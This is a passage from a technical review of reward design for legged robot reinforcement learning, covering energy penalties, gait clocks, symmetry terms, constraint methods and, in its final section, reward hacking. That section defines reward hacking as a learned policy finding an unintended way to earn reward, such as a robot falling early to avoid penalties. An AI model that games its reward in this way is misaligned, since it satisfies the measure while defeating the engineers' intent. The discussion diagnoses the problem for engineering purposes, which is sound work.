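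Compared with the controller, the learned policies used 65 per cent less energy for the walk, 47 per cent less for the trot and 3 per cent less for the bounce. The controller does not optimise for energy use, so these figures mostly measure the benefit of doing so. They do not show that each gait was the best one for its speed.

The researchers ran the controller with each gait over a range of speeds. The walk used less energy than the trot at low speeds, and the bounce used less than the trot at high speeds. However, they tested the walk only up to 0.7 metres per second and the bounce only from 1.0, so the trot was the only gait they tested at 0.9.

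On the physical A1, the feet landed in the same order as in simulation. The robot averaged 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second, close to the two lower targets and 14 per cent above the highest. The walk and the trot kept their patterns when the researchers strapped on a kilogram of water, twice the largest load in training. They did not try this with the bounce, because the extra weight would have stopped the operator from lifting the robot quickly in an emergency.

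### How a small penalty can select the gait

Fu and colleagues give no unit for the energy figures. If they are joules, the trot's 41.2 joules per metre is about a third of the energy needed to lift the robot by one metre, which is plausible. In simulation, the trot averaged 0.970 metres per second, so its power was about 40 watts. The reward per step was then roughly:

| Part of the reward | Calculation | Points |
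|---|---|---|
| Alive bonus | 20 × 0.9 | +18.0 |
| Speed error | −20 × 0.07 | −1.4 |
| Energy | −0.04 × 40 | −1.6 |
| Total | | 15.0 |

This leaves out sideways movement, turning and changes of speed within a stride, so the true total was somewhat lower.

The energy penalty is less than a tenth the size of the bonus, but it is the only term that separates gaits that move the robot at the same speed, since they all get the same bonus and speed penalty. A trot as wasteful as the model-predictive controller's would lose 3.0 points for energy instead of 1.6 and score 13.6. This 1.4-point difference matters because the update compares attempts.

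If the energy penalty were much larger, the robot could earn more reward by slowing down or standing still. At the present weight, slowing the trot from 0.9 to 0.8 metres per second would reduce the energy penalty by about 0.16 points but lose 2 points for speed. The energy term can therefore influence how the robot moves its legs without making it walk more slowly.

### How close the gaits are to those of animals

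A small animal has to move its legs faster than a large one to reach the same speed, so biologists compare gaits using the Froude number:

F = v² / (g × h)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the hip height. Animals of similar build but different sizes tend to use the same gait at the same Froude number.

| Robot or animal | Walk | Trot | Bounce (canter or gallop in animals) |
|---|---|---|---|
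| A1 | 0.059 | 0.316 | 1.110 |
| Sheep | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Horses | 0.07 | 0.61 | 1.70 |
| Dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 |

The A1's Froude numbers are closest to those of sheep for all three gaits, and its walk is also close to a horse's. These matches are weaker evidence than they seem because the animal figures come from the speeds at which the animals change gait, whereas the A1's come from three speeds that the researchers chose. Three speeds are too few to show where the robot itself would change gait. The bounce also matches almost perfectly only because the physical robot ran faster than its target of 1.5 metres per second, at which its Froude number would have been about 0.85.

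The comparison does support the order of the gaits. With the same formula and weights, the robot walked at the lowest speed, trotted at the middle one and spent much of its time in the air at the highest.

### Removing the energy term or the rough ground

When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy made the robot tap its feet on the ground at high frequency. One simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. Such rapid movements could burn out a real robot's motors. The remaining terms concern only speed and direction, so a robot that taps its feet can score as well as one that trots.

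The energy term discourages tapping because each landing wastes energy. Over a full stride at a steady speed on level ground, the robot's kinetic and potential energy return to their starting values, so the net work done by its motors is lost to impacts, slipping and friction. Reducing this work also reduced torque, sudden changes in torque, foot slip, joint speed and large commands. Engineers often penalise these separately, but this reward had no terms for them.

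The energy term did not produce natural gaits by itself. The researchers normally trained the robot on bumpy ground, and when they used flat ground with the same reward, all ten runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits, with the body tilted in the examples they show. Lifting its feet well clear of the ground keeps a robot from catching them on bumps but gains it nothing on a flat surface. The bumps replaced a reward for foot clearance and the random pushes that other researchers use to make a policy robust.

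Other restrictions narrowed the choice of movements. The policy could command the hip joints only 0.15 radians either side of a standing pose, and the other joints only 0.4. An episode ended if the body dropped below 0.28 metres, rolled more than 0.4 radians or pitched more than 0.2. The pitch limit is only about 11 degrees, which may have favoured a level bounce over a bound, in which the front and rear pairs of feet land alternately and the body rocks. The reward formula is short partly because the terrain and these limits also shaped the gait.

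On rougher ground, with sharper bumps and larger random changes in friction and load, the slow policy learned an irregular walk. On rocks, the physical robot often cut a step short when a foot hit something, and on loose planks its footfalls had no regular rhythm. The researchers say the irregular steps were not caused by the optional penalties for hard impacts, which were meant to protect the hardware on such ground.

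### Why one policy found only two gaits

A useful robot needs one policy for all speeds. Fu and colleagues first trained a single policy on random target speeds, with the same reward. It learned to walk and trot but never to bounce, so it trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy.

They attribute this to the difficulty of learning several gaits while also learning to move forward. The reward formula may explain why the policy kept trotting. If trotting at 1.5 metres per second used 20 joules per metre more than bouncing, the reward would be only 1.2 points lower per step, out of a total of about 24. To gain those points, the policy would have to change the timing of all four legs at once, and a half-finished change could make the robot fall. The trot would then be a local optimum. The policy also uses the same parameters at every speed, so a trot learned at medium speed carries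 over to high speed.

The fix used distillation, training one network to reproduce the outputs of others. The new policy learned to copy the motor commands of the three single-speed policies, the experts, at the speed each was trained for. At random speeds in between, it learned from the reward alone. Its speed input was a blend of the two nearest experts, so 1.2 metres per second, halfway between 0.9 and 1.5, was represented as half trot and half bounce.

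The researchers steadily reduced the weight given to copying to zero over 2,500 updates, then trained for another 2,500 on the reward alone. The finished policy changed gait smoothly on the physical robot as the target speed changed. The failed attempt had used the same reward, so the different result came from where the learning started.

### Prescribing a gait with a clock

An engineer who needs a particular gait can write it into the reward. One way is to reward the robot for imitating recorded or computed movements, but good recordings are hard to find. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020), by Siekmann and colleagues, instead defines a two-legged robot's gaits by when each foot should be on the ground.

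The method uses a clock that runs from 0 to 1 during each stride. The reward penalises any force between a foot and the ground when that foot should be swinging, and penalises the foot's speed when it should be standing. The engineer specifies the timing, and the policy learns the joint movements.

For a four-legged robot, each leg runs on the same clock with its own offset. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* gives these offsets as fractions of a stride:

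| Gait | Left hind | Left front | Right front | Right hind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Bound | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half-bound | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Rotary gallop | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The policy needs the clock as an input. Without it, the policy could not distinguish two moments when the robot's posture is the same but the reward for lifting a foot is different.

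For each leg of the Go2, the clock penalties are:

- in the swing phase, 0.15 × (1 − exp(−0.001 × force in newtons))
- in the stance phase, 0.15 × (1 − exp(−2 × foot speed in metres per second))

The robot loses 0.13 points if a foot moves at 1 metre per second when it should be standing. It loses only 0.011 if a foot carries 75 newtons, about half the weight of a 15-kilogram robot, when it should be swinging. These two penalties alone would do little to make a stationary robot lift its feet. A separate term for foot height gives a stronger incentive, since a foot 5 centimetres too low in the middle of its swing reduces the score by about 0.095 points. Labelling the phases "swing" and "stance" produces a gait only if the weights make stepping score higher than standing.

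A strict clock also has the drawback that if a foot lands early on a rock, it may still be scheduled to swing. *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024) gives each leg its own clock and adjusts it using the force under the foot. The reward encodes only general properties of a gait, so more of the coordination between legs can emerge from contact with the ground.

### Adding symmetry

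A robot can follow the clock and still limp, for example by bending one leg much more than its partner. In *Symmetry-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Versatile Quadrupedal Gait Generation*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) penalized the robot when two legs with the same clock offset had different joint angles. The penalty applies to the diagonal pairs in a trot, to the front and hind pairs in a bound, and to no pair in a gallop.

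The 2024 formula for this penalty lacks a minus sign in its exponent, so, taken literally, it would reward mismatched legs. The 2025 version for the Go2 includes the minus sign. With that version, a difference of 0.1 radians in each of three joints lowers the reward by about 0.12 points.

Both papers also run the clock backward when the robot has to walk backward, so that the backward gait is the forward gait in reverse. This changes the timing that the other terms reward but adds no new term. The engineer also sets the rhythm. As speed rises from very low to a Froude number of 1, the Go2 formula reduces each foot's time on the ground from 56 to about 28 per cent of a stride and shortens the stride's duration by 62 per cent. Fu and colleagues left all of this to the optimiser.

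Ding and colleagues first trained a separate policy for each of four gaits on the Petoi Bittle, a small robot with one shoulder joint and one knee joint per leg. Each policy took less than three hours to train. They tested a bound at 0.1 metres per second on the physical Bittle. In simulation, the robot followed its speed commands less accurately when bounding backward, which they attribute to the weight of its head. The rule that backward motion should mirror forward motion assumes a front-to-back symmetry that real robots only partly have.

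The 2025 study trained one policy to trot, bound, half-bound and gallop on the Go2, and to switch between these gaits. The study reports more accurate speeds, better-coordinated footfalls and less energy per distance than policies trained without symmetry, and the gaits also worked on the physical robot. The reward had no energy term, so the energy saving was indirect. Because the comparison was with policies trained without the symmetry rules, it does not show whether prescribing symmetry saves more energy than penalizing power directly.

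### Making the gait a command

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, made the gait an input that a person can change while the robot moves. Their policy for the Unitree Go1 receives eight settings besides the speed command: three for the timing of the feet, and one each for step frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and foot height. During training, the software picks these settings at random and rewards the robot for matching them.

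The settings must not conflict with the speed command. For instance, rewarding a fixed distance between the left and right feet would penalise fast turns, in which the feet have to move sideways. Margolis and Agrawal therefore calculate where each foot should land for the current speed and timing, and reward the robot for placing the foot there.

They also combine the terms in an unusual way:

r = r_task × exp(0.02 × r_aux)

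Here r_task is the positive reward for following the speed command, and r_aux is the negative sum of all the other terms. Penalties of about 35 points halve the reward and penalties of 70 cut it to a quarter, but it never drops below zero. This protects against deliberate falls, as clipping did for ANYmal, while reducing any penalty still raises the reward. When the robot barely follows the command, however, r_task is close to zero and the penalties have little effect.

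#### The cost in speed and energy

For comparison, the researchers trained a policy without any gait terms. On flat ground it earned 96 per cent of the maximum speed reward, against 95 for the commanded trot, 94 for pronking (jumping with all four feet together), 91 for pacing (moving the left pair and the right pair in turn) and 88 for bounding. The advantage of the policy without gait terms was largest when the robot had to run fast and turn quickly at the same time. A fixed step frequency of 2 strides per second also made high speeds harder to reach.

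Prescribing the gait saved energy, however. These are the average mechanical powers in simulation, in watts:

| Gait | 0 m/s | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 9 | 24 | 53 | 98 |
| Pace | 13 | 25 | 55 | 99 |
| Pronk | 32 | 43 | 68 | 112 |
| Bound | 22 | 39 | 78 | 127 |
| No gait terms | 17 | 35 | 64 | 102 |

At 1 metre per second, the trot used about 30 per cent less power than the policy free to choose its own movements. At 3 metres per second, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. So a policy that is free to find an efficient gait will not necessarily find one. This does not contradict Fu and colleagues, because the free policy had penalties on torque and joint speed but none on power.

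The table also suggests that the A1's bounce may have been only the most efficient gait the optimiser found under its restrictions. On the Go1, the trot used less power than jumping with all four feet together at every speed up to 3 metres per second. If the A1's energy figures are in joules, its bounce used about 130 watts at 1.44 metres per second, more than twice what the Go1's trot used at 2 metres per second. The robots and the training ground differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

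#### What an operator can do with it

Margolis and Agrawal trained a policy only on flat ground, then tested it on simulated platforms up to 16 centimetres high. Trotting and pacing robots stayed up for 88 and 87 per cent of the time limit, compared with 83 per cent for a policy trained without gait terms. Pronking and bounding robots reached 82 per cent, so the gait terms helped only when the operator chose trotting or pacing.

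On the physical Go1, quick steps let the robot sprint on slippery ground where slower steps failed. On stairs, the robot had to step slowly and lift its feet high. The operator got it under a bar 22 centimetres above the floor by lowering its body. The policy without gait terms could not do this because it had learned only one body height in training. The operator made all of these adjustments by command, without retraining the robot.

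The range of gaits was still limited. During training, the software selected from trotting, pacing, bounding and pronking, in which the feet move in pairs or all together. The options did not include the A1's slow walk, which moves one foot at a time.

### Gaits as rules about foot contact

DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, trained the A1 on six gaits, including a walk, by listing which feet should be in the air in each pose. The trot has two poses, one for each diagonal pair. The ordinary reward at each time step contains eight terms similar to ANYmal's. When the robot reaches the next pose in the list, the software multiplies that time step's reward by 1,000. Because the software multiplies the reward instead of adding a fixed bonus, a robot that moves its feet in the right order but doesn't follow its speed command earns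 much less than one that does both.

This reward would encourage the robot to rush through the poses, so the software also sets a minimum time between them. The policy receives the last pose the robot reached as an input. Without that input, the policy learned more slowly for all six gaits, even when the researchers gave it the previous 12 time steps instead.

In *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues (2026) specify gaits in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over a period of time. For example, a rule could require two diagonal feet to land within 0.05 seconds of each other. Their constraints cover both safety limits and leg synchronisation. They present the method as a response to fixed, hand-written rewards that give engineers little control over gait.

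With six policies for the same robot, DeFazio and colleagues could measure how the best gait depends on the ground. Their energy figures have no stated unit and are not comparable with those of Fu and colleagues, but they do allow a ranking:

| Gait | Energy per metre, flat | Energy per metre, steep uphill | Average falls, steep uphill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 2,165 | 5,232 | 5.51 |
| Pace | 2,999 | 3,489 | 3.09 |
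| Walk | 4,272 | 6,049 | 2.73 |
| Bound | 4,658 | 5,119 | 5.70 |

On flat ground, the trot used the least energy, and none of the robots fell. On the steep climb, the trot was one of the worst gaits, and the pace used a third less energy, so an engineer who prescribed a trot after testing on flat ground would have chosen badly for the hill. Robots using the walk fell least often, but the researchers ran them at half the speed of the others, which gave them an advantage.

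Someone or something must therefore choose the prescribed gait. In *Walk These Ways*, a person chooses it with a remote control. DeFazio and colleagues suggest training a second policy to choose a gait for the terrain, which would need its own reward.

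## Fewer reward terms, or limits in place of penalties

Engineers usually control a robot's gait by adding reward terms, and one 2026 reward for a walking robot has 23. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues argue in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) that the 20 or more terms common for humanoids make a reward difficult to tune. Changing one term's weight shifts the balance among all the terms, and the engineer must train the robot again to see the effect. Kim, Oh and colleagues write in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) that this tuning often takes several months.

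A weight also has no physical meaning. A motor's data sheet may list its maximum torque in newton-metres, but the engineer can't use it to work out how many points of reward to subtract for each newton-metre.

### One torque penalty at three weights

Suppose a motor can safely apply at most 3 newton-metres, and the engineer subtracts w × τ² from the reward at every step, where τ is the torque and w the weight. The robot can behave in three ways:

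- stand still, with a constant torque of 1 newton-metre and a speed score of 0.37
- walk carefully, with a constant 2 newton-metres and a speed score of 0.90
- walk hard, with 1.5 newton-metres on nine steps in ten, 6 on the tenth, and a speed score of 1.00

The average squared torques are 1, 4 and 5.6, which gives these average rewards per time step:

| Weight | Stand | Walk carefully | Walk hard | Best |
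|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.89 | Walk hard |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Walk carefully |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | −0.30 | −0.69 | Stand |

With the lowest weight, the robot overloads the motor, and with the highest, it doesn't walk. Careful walking scores highest only when the weight is between about 0.06 and 0.18. Nobody could work out that range from the 3 newton-metre limit alone, because the penalty depends on average squared torque and the limit applies to peak torque. If the hard walk reached 6 newton-metres on only one step in twenty, its average squared torque would drop to 3.9, and no weight would make careful walking score highest.

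Penalising only the torque above the limit targets the peaks, but the penalty still needs a weight. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) tried this on a simulated Unitree Go2, with one shared weight for exceeding any of its limits, including those on torque, joint speed and tilt. They tested weights of 0.1, 10 and 50, and only 10 produced a stable trot. Even with that weight, the robot exceeded its torque limit about 15 times as often as one trained with a method that handles limits separately from the reward, and its peaks were 37.8 newton-metres above the limit.

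### A humanoid in 15 minutes

Seo and colleagues add a reward term only when the robot needs it. They trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, to walk in simulation in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, then ran the policies on the physical robots. They describe the reward as having fewer than ten terms:

- matching the commanded speed
- matching the commanded turning rate
- lifting each swinging foot to a set height
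- staying close to a default pose
- keeping the feet parallel
- not crossing the feet
- keeping the torso upright
- staying in a valid, non-fallen state (an alive bonus)
- changing commands smoothly

Counted this way, the reward has nine terms, as many as ANYmal's 2021 reward. It has no terms for joint acceleration, torque, collisions or air time, but it adds several for posture and the feet. The paper doesn't give the weights.

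Other parts of the training replace some common reward terms. An episode ends when any body part except the feet touches the ground, so the robot loses all the later rewards it could have earned in that episode. The researchers also use mirror images of the robot's experience, as in STRIDE, to encourage a symmetrical walk without a symmetry term.

The simulator varies friction, mass, motor response and the delay before a command takes effect, and pushes the robot every 5 to 10 seconds. A gait that works only under exact conditions often fails, so it scores poorly even though no term penalises fragile walking. One command in five is to stand still, which keeps the robot from learning to step in place constantly. The penalties start small and grow as the episodes get longer.

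Much of the speed comes from the learning algorithms, FastSAC (a version of soft actor-critic) and FastTD3, both of which reuse past steps. PPO was much slower with the same reward and struggled when the pushes came every 1 to 3 seconds. Seo and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.97, which is lower than usual, so a reward 50 steps away counts for 22 per cent of its value instead of 61. They compared algorithms but not reward functions, so we can't tell from the experiments how much longer a 20-term reward would have taken.

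Some of the design has therefore moved out of the reward, but this can still save work. With the termination rule, the engineer no longer has to decide how many points to deduct when a knee touches the ground. Randomising the physics saves less work, because someone has to choose how strong the pushes are and how much the friction varies.

Kordos and colleagues gave the Go2 only three reward terms: speed tracking, turn tracking and a penalty on mechanical power. They also gave it a map of the ground around it. Together, the map and the power penalty made a reward term for foot height unnecessary. The robot lifted its feet about 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. Without the map, it got less than half as far through the levels of increasingly difficult terrain, and it kept one leg stretched out in front to feel for obstacles.

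### Limits in physical units

Kim and colleagues divide the design into rewards, which the algorithm should maximise, and constraints, which the robot should only satisfy. They look for the policy π that solves:

maximise J(π) subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every constraint k

Here J(π) is the expected return, C_k(π) is the expected discounted sum of the k-th cost, and d_k is the limit on that sum. Each cost measures one thing the engineer wants to restrict.

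The torque cost, for instance, is the share of joints outside their permitted torque range at each step. Its average may be at most 0.025. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sum in the formula is 100 times the average, so d_k is 2.5. Other constraints directly limit the average of a physical quantity, such as how fast a foot slips while on the ground.

The reward has three terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth commands. Eleven constraints cover joint angles, joint speeds, torques, body contact, body height and tilt, the gait, unwanted body motion, slipping, foot clearance, maximum foot height and symmetry.

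#### How the algorithm enforces a limit

The algorithm adds a logarithmic barrier for each constraint and maximises:

J(π) + Σ log(d_k − C_k(π)) / t

The gap d_k − C_k(π) is how far the cost is below its limit, and Kim and colleagues set t to 100. When the gap is 1, the objective falls at a rate of 0.01 per unit of cost. The rate rises to 0.1 at a gap of 0.1, and to 1 at a gap of 0.01. A constraint therefore has almost no effect until the robot gets close to the limit, where the effect becomes strong.

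The logarithm is undefined when the robot exceeds a limit, as an untrained robot nearly always does. The algorithm therefore loosens the limit to just above the robot's current level. If the body touches the ground on 40 per cent of time steps and the final limit is 2.5 per cent, the temporary limit is 40.05 per cent. When the robot gets down to 39 per cent, the limit drops to 39.05, and so on until it reaches 2.5.

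The algorithm must also predict each future cost, just as the critic predicts future reward. Kim and colleagues use one network with a separate output for each constraint. With ten constraints, it has 0.1 million parameters, compared with 1 million for ten separate networks, and reaches a similar reward.

#### Seven robots

Kim and colleagues trained policies for six four-legged robots and the two-legged Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. The simulated robots stayed within all their limits. The results for the four-legged Raibo and for Atlas include:

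| Quantity | Raibo | Limit | Atlas | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of joints beyond their torque range | 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of steps with body contact | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Foot slip (m/s) | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Foot clearance (m) | 0.11 | at least 0.07 | 0.17 | at least 0.15 |

The physical Raibo also stayed within its limits for joint angle, speed and torque over about 25 minutes of outdoor walking.

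To test whether the design carries over between robots, the researchers tuned a conventional reward with twelve terms for Raibo. They then used it on ANYmal C, which weighs twice as much, changing only the coefficient on the torque term, in proportion to mass. ANYmal followed its commands poorly and moved its hips far from their normal position, because the sizes of several reward terms had changed with the robot. With constraints, it followed commands about as well as Raibo had.

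On Raibo itself, the twelve-term reward gave more accurate speeds than the constraints did, with an error of 0.359 compared with 0.498. Kim and colleagues attribute the larger error to their squared-error tracking term. When they used an exponential term like ANYmal's and new weights, the error with constraints fell to 0.367.

They also recorded how an engineer might tune a simple simulated robot that slips too much:

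| Setting | Foot slip (m/s) | Speed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 1 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| Penalty weight 100 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Penalty weight 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Limit of 0.1 m/s | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Fixing slip, body contact and the wrong gait took nine training runs with penalties and three with constraints. The researchers staged the comparison to demonstrate their method, and an engineer with better first guesses for the penalty weights would have needed fewer runs. But an engineer who wants less than 0.1 metres per second of slip can enter that number as a limit, whereas using a penalty requires searching for the weight that produces it.

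### Constraints as terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, enforce limits without cost predictions or a new algorithm. Whenever the robot exceeds a limit, the training software reduces the value of its present and future rewards, as though the episode had some chance of ending there. The simulated robot keeps walking. The termination probability is:

δ = the largest value, over all limits, of p × (present violation / recent worst violation)

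The software caps the fraction at 1, and p is the highest termination probability for that limit. Suppose a joint applies a torque of 4.5 newton-metres, the limit is 3, the highest recent torque was 6 and p is 0.25. The torque is 1.5 over the limit, half the worst recent excess of 3, so δ is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The present reward and all later ones then count for 87.5 per cent of their value. If this happens on ten steps in a row, later rewards count for 26 per cent of their value.

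As training removes the worst violations, a small violation becomes a larger fraction of the worst recent one, so the method keeps discouraging violations without a new weight. The method requires positive rewards, because with negative ones the robot would gain by breaking its limits, just as the robot in the room example could gain by falling. Kim and colleagues' three reward terms are all penalties, so they would not work with this method unchanged.

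The researchers tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with limits including 3 newton-metres of torque, 16 radians per second of joint speed and 50 newtons of force on a foot. In simulation on flat ground, the robot exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. With a version of an earlier constrained method, it did so 8 per cent of the time and earned less reward for following commands.

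The robot learned nothing under two stricter versions. In one, any violation cut off all later reward. In the other, the amount of reward lost still grew with the size of the violation, but p was 1 for every limit, so only the worst violations cut off all later reward. An untrained robot almost always breaks some limit, which probably left it too little reward to learn from. In the version that worked, Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 only for collisions and hard footfalls. For the other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, much like the growing penalties in other rewards.

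They also used limits for style, such as a level body and a minimum time in the air for each foot, but switched these off on rough ground. The physical robot had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, and it succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts, compared with only 34 per cent when the style limits were always on. The rate was lower with the limits on because the robot has to tilt its body to climb onto a platform, so even a style limit set in physical units can be wrong for the terrain.

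#### Are gait terms needed at all?

Kordos and colleagues use the same termination method, but only for limits that protect the robot. They trained versions of the Go2 with different parts added or removed. Cost of transport is energy divided by the product of the robot's weight and the distance. The last column shows the share of steps on which the worst joint exceeded its worst limit.

| Version | Terrain level reached | Cost of transport | Violations |
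|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward, after Rudin and colleagues | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |
| Limits and power penalty | 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| The same, plus gait limits | 2.7 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Limits, no power penalty | 3.7 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| Power penalty, with limits written as penalties | 3.0 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Power penalty, no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |

The three-term reward with limits matched the conventional reward on rough terrain and used 56 per cent less energy. Robots trained with the conventional reward violated the limits more often, partly because that reward didn't include them. Writing the same limits as penalties gives a closer comparison, and it still led to nearly four times as many violations as the version with limits.

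Adding limits on air time and on the number of feet touching the ground made the robot bound instead of trot, which used more energy and made it worse on rough terrain. Kordos and colleagues conclude that gait terms are unnecessary and can do harm. Their evidence applies when an engineer wants efficient walking and doesn't mind which gait produces it. Their policy trots at every speed, whereas the policies of Fu and colleagues switched to a walk at low speeds. Kim and colleagues, who wanted to choose between a trot and a bound, kept a constraint on foot timing. For humanoids, Seo and colleagues kept terms for posture and foot height.

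According to Kordos and colleagues, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the termination method beyond PPO to algorithms that reuse stored experience, and tests it on a simulated human body moved by muscles.

### Putting the task first

A limit suits something the robot must not exceed, but energy use has no natural limit. The engineer wants as little of it as possible without making the robot worse at its task. Mahankali, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy*, apply a method called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), which solves:

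minimise F(π) subject to J(π) = the highest task return any policy can earn

Here F(π) is the energy use and J(π) is the return from the task alone. Nobody knows the highest possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains two policies. The reference policy learns from the task reward only. The main policy learns to maximise α × J − F, where α sets how much the task counts relative to energy.

If the reference policy earns 100 points on the task and the main policy only 90, α rises and the main policy concentrates more on the task. If the main policy earns more than the reference, α falls and saving energy counts for more. (The paper prints the update for α with the opposite sign, which would do the reverse, but its formula for the whole objective implies this direction.)

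#### Results on the Unitree Go1

The researchers compared EIPO with PPO at nine fixed energy weights, from 0 to 0.02, with three training runs for each. When the task was to run as fast as possible in simulation, EIPO reached 2.86 metres per second. PPO reached 2.12 without an energy penalty and between 1.37 and 1.64 with one.

EIPO also followed speed commands better than PPO on flat ground, although it used more energy at low speeds than PPO with a tuned weight. On rough ground, it followed commands of 0.4 metres per second and above better than tuned PPO and used less energy.

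EIPO ended up faster than PPO trained without an energy penalty, so protecting the task from the penalty can't fully explain these results. PPO without the penalty optimises speed alone, so it must have stopped at a local optimum. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that changing the weight during training helps, and that an energy penalty may improve exploration. EIPO also runs attempts with two policies for each update. If each policy gets a full batch, EIPO learns from twice as much simulated experience, which may account for some of the gain.

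On the physical Go1, the EIPO policy reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the test ended, while a PPO policy with an energy penalty reached about 1.5. That PPO policy was one of the slower ones in simulation. The researchers judged the faster policies without a penalty too unsafe to run on the robot.

#### When the best simulated score is the wrong goal

EIPO is designed to protect the task score in the simulator. In Kordos and colleagues' Go2 experiment, the version without a power penalty reached the highest terrain level in simulation, so a rule that strictly put the task score first would favour it. On the physical robot, that version failed all five attempts at a sequence of two platforms and a ramp, while the version with the penalty completed four of five.

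The version without the power penalty used a bounding gait, with all feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which made it sensitive to timing. Adding a 20-millisecond delay in simulation raised its speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 metres per second, while the error of the version with the penalty rose from 0.19 to 0.26. The penalty made the robot slightly less accurate in simulation without the delay, but improved its performance in the real world.

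### What the engineer still has to choose

| Method | Reward terms | Still set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | About 9 | Weights, default pose, foot height, strength of the pushes |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | Reward weights, 11 limits, timing of the gait |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Command tracking | Limits, highest termination probabilities, what counts as flat ground |
| Kordos and colleagues | 3 | Limits, weight of the power penalty |
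| Mahankali and colleagues | Task reward and energy | Task reward, starting energy weight, power cut-off |

Limits are easiest to choose when they describe the hardware. Kim and colleagues took the ranges for joint speed and torque automatically from each robot's description file. But they set the limits on slipping and unwanted body motion from training logs, so an engineer has to train a robot before knowing what limit is reasonable. They also adjusted the torque weight for each robot, and it was 30 times larger for the small Mini-cheetah than for Atlas.

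The method for enforcing limits also has settings to choose, including t. When Kim and colleagues raised t from 100 to 1,000, the robot exceeded its limit on unwanted body motion. With t at 10, the robot stayed so far inside its limits that it followed commands less well. However, the same settings worked for all seven robots, which a set of reward weights rarely does.

EIPO removes the search for a fixed energy weight, but Mahankali and colleagues still used different starting weights, 0.005 for some tasks and 0.0002 for others. EIPO also puts the task ahead of saving energy, so it doesn't guarantee that the motors are protected. When training policies to follow fast commands, the researchers ended an episode whenever the robot drew more than 800 watts, because high speeds would otherwise trigger the physical robot's emergency stop.

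*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that earlier work on constraints as terminations had not examined how the terminations interact with the reward terms. They must interact, because a violation removes a share of all future reward, so the penalty for breaking a limit is small when the robot is earning little reward.

Constraints also act only during training. Kordos and colleagues note that their method gives no formal guarantee once the robot is deployed. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) instead allows separate limits for training and deployment, so an engineer can adjust them on the finished robot.

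## High reward from an unintended way of moving

Penalties and limits cover only what the engineer thought to measure, so a robot can satisfy all of them, earn a high return and still move in a way nobody wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Falling early to avoid penalties, as in the room example, is one case.

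A strange gait can have other causes. The reward may favour the intended gait, but training may have stopped before the robot learned it. The floor or the simulator may also have made the strange gait easier than it should be.

To find out whether the reward is at fault, an engineer can write a controller by hand that performs the intended movement, then calculate its return. Suppose the learned gait scores 900. If the intended gait scores 700, the engineer has to change the reward or rule out the learned gait in some other way. If it scores 1,200, the reward already favors the intended gait, and training failed to find it. If it also scores 900, the reward doesn't distinguish between the two, and which one the robot learns will depend on something else.

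### When the measure allows another solution

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They used a simulator to build a map of many gaits, so that a damaged robot could try a few until one worked. They sorted the gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, in five levels from 0 to 100 per cent. With six feet, that makes 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and they looked for the fastest gait in each.

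The gaits came from an evolutionary search, not policy-gradient learning. Each gait was a list of 36 numbers that set how the joints swing. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps a map of the fastest gait found for each combination of foot contacts. It randomly changes a gait from the map, simulates the result, and stores the new gait if the place for its combination is empty or holds a slower gait. After 20 million tries, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits.

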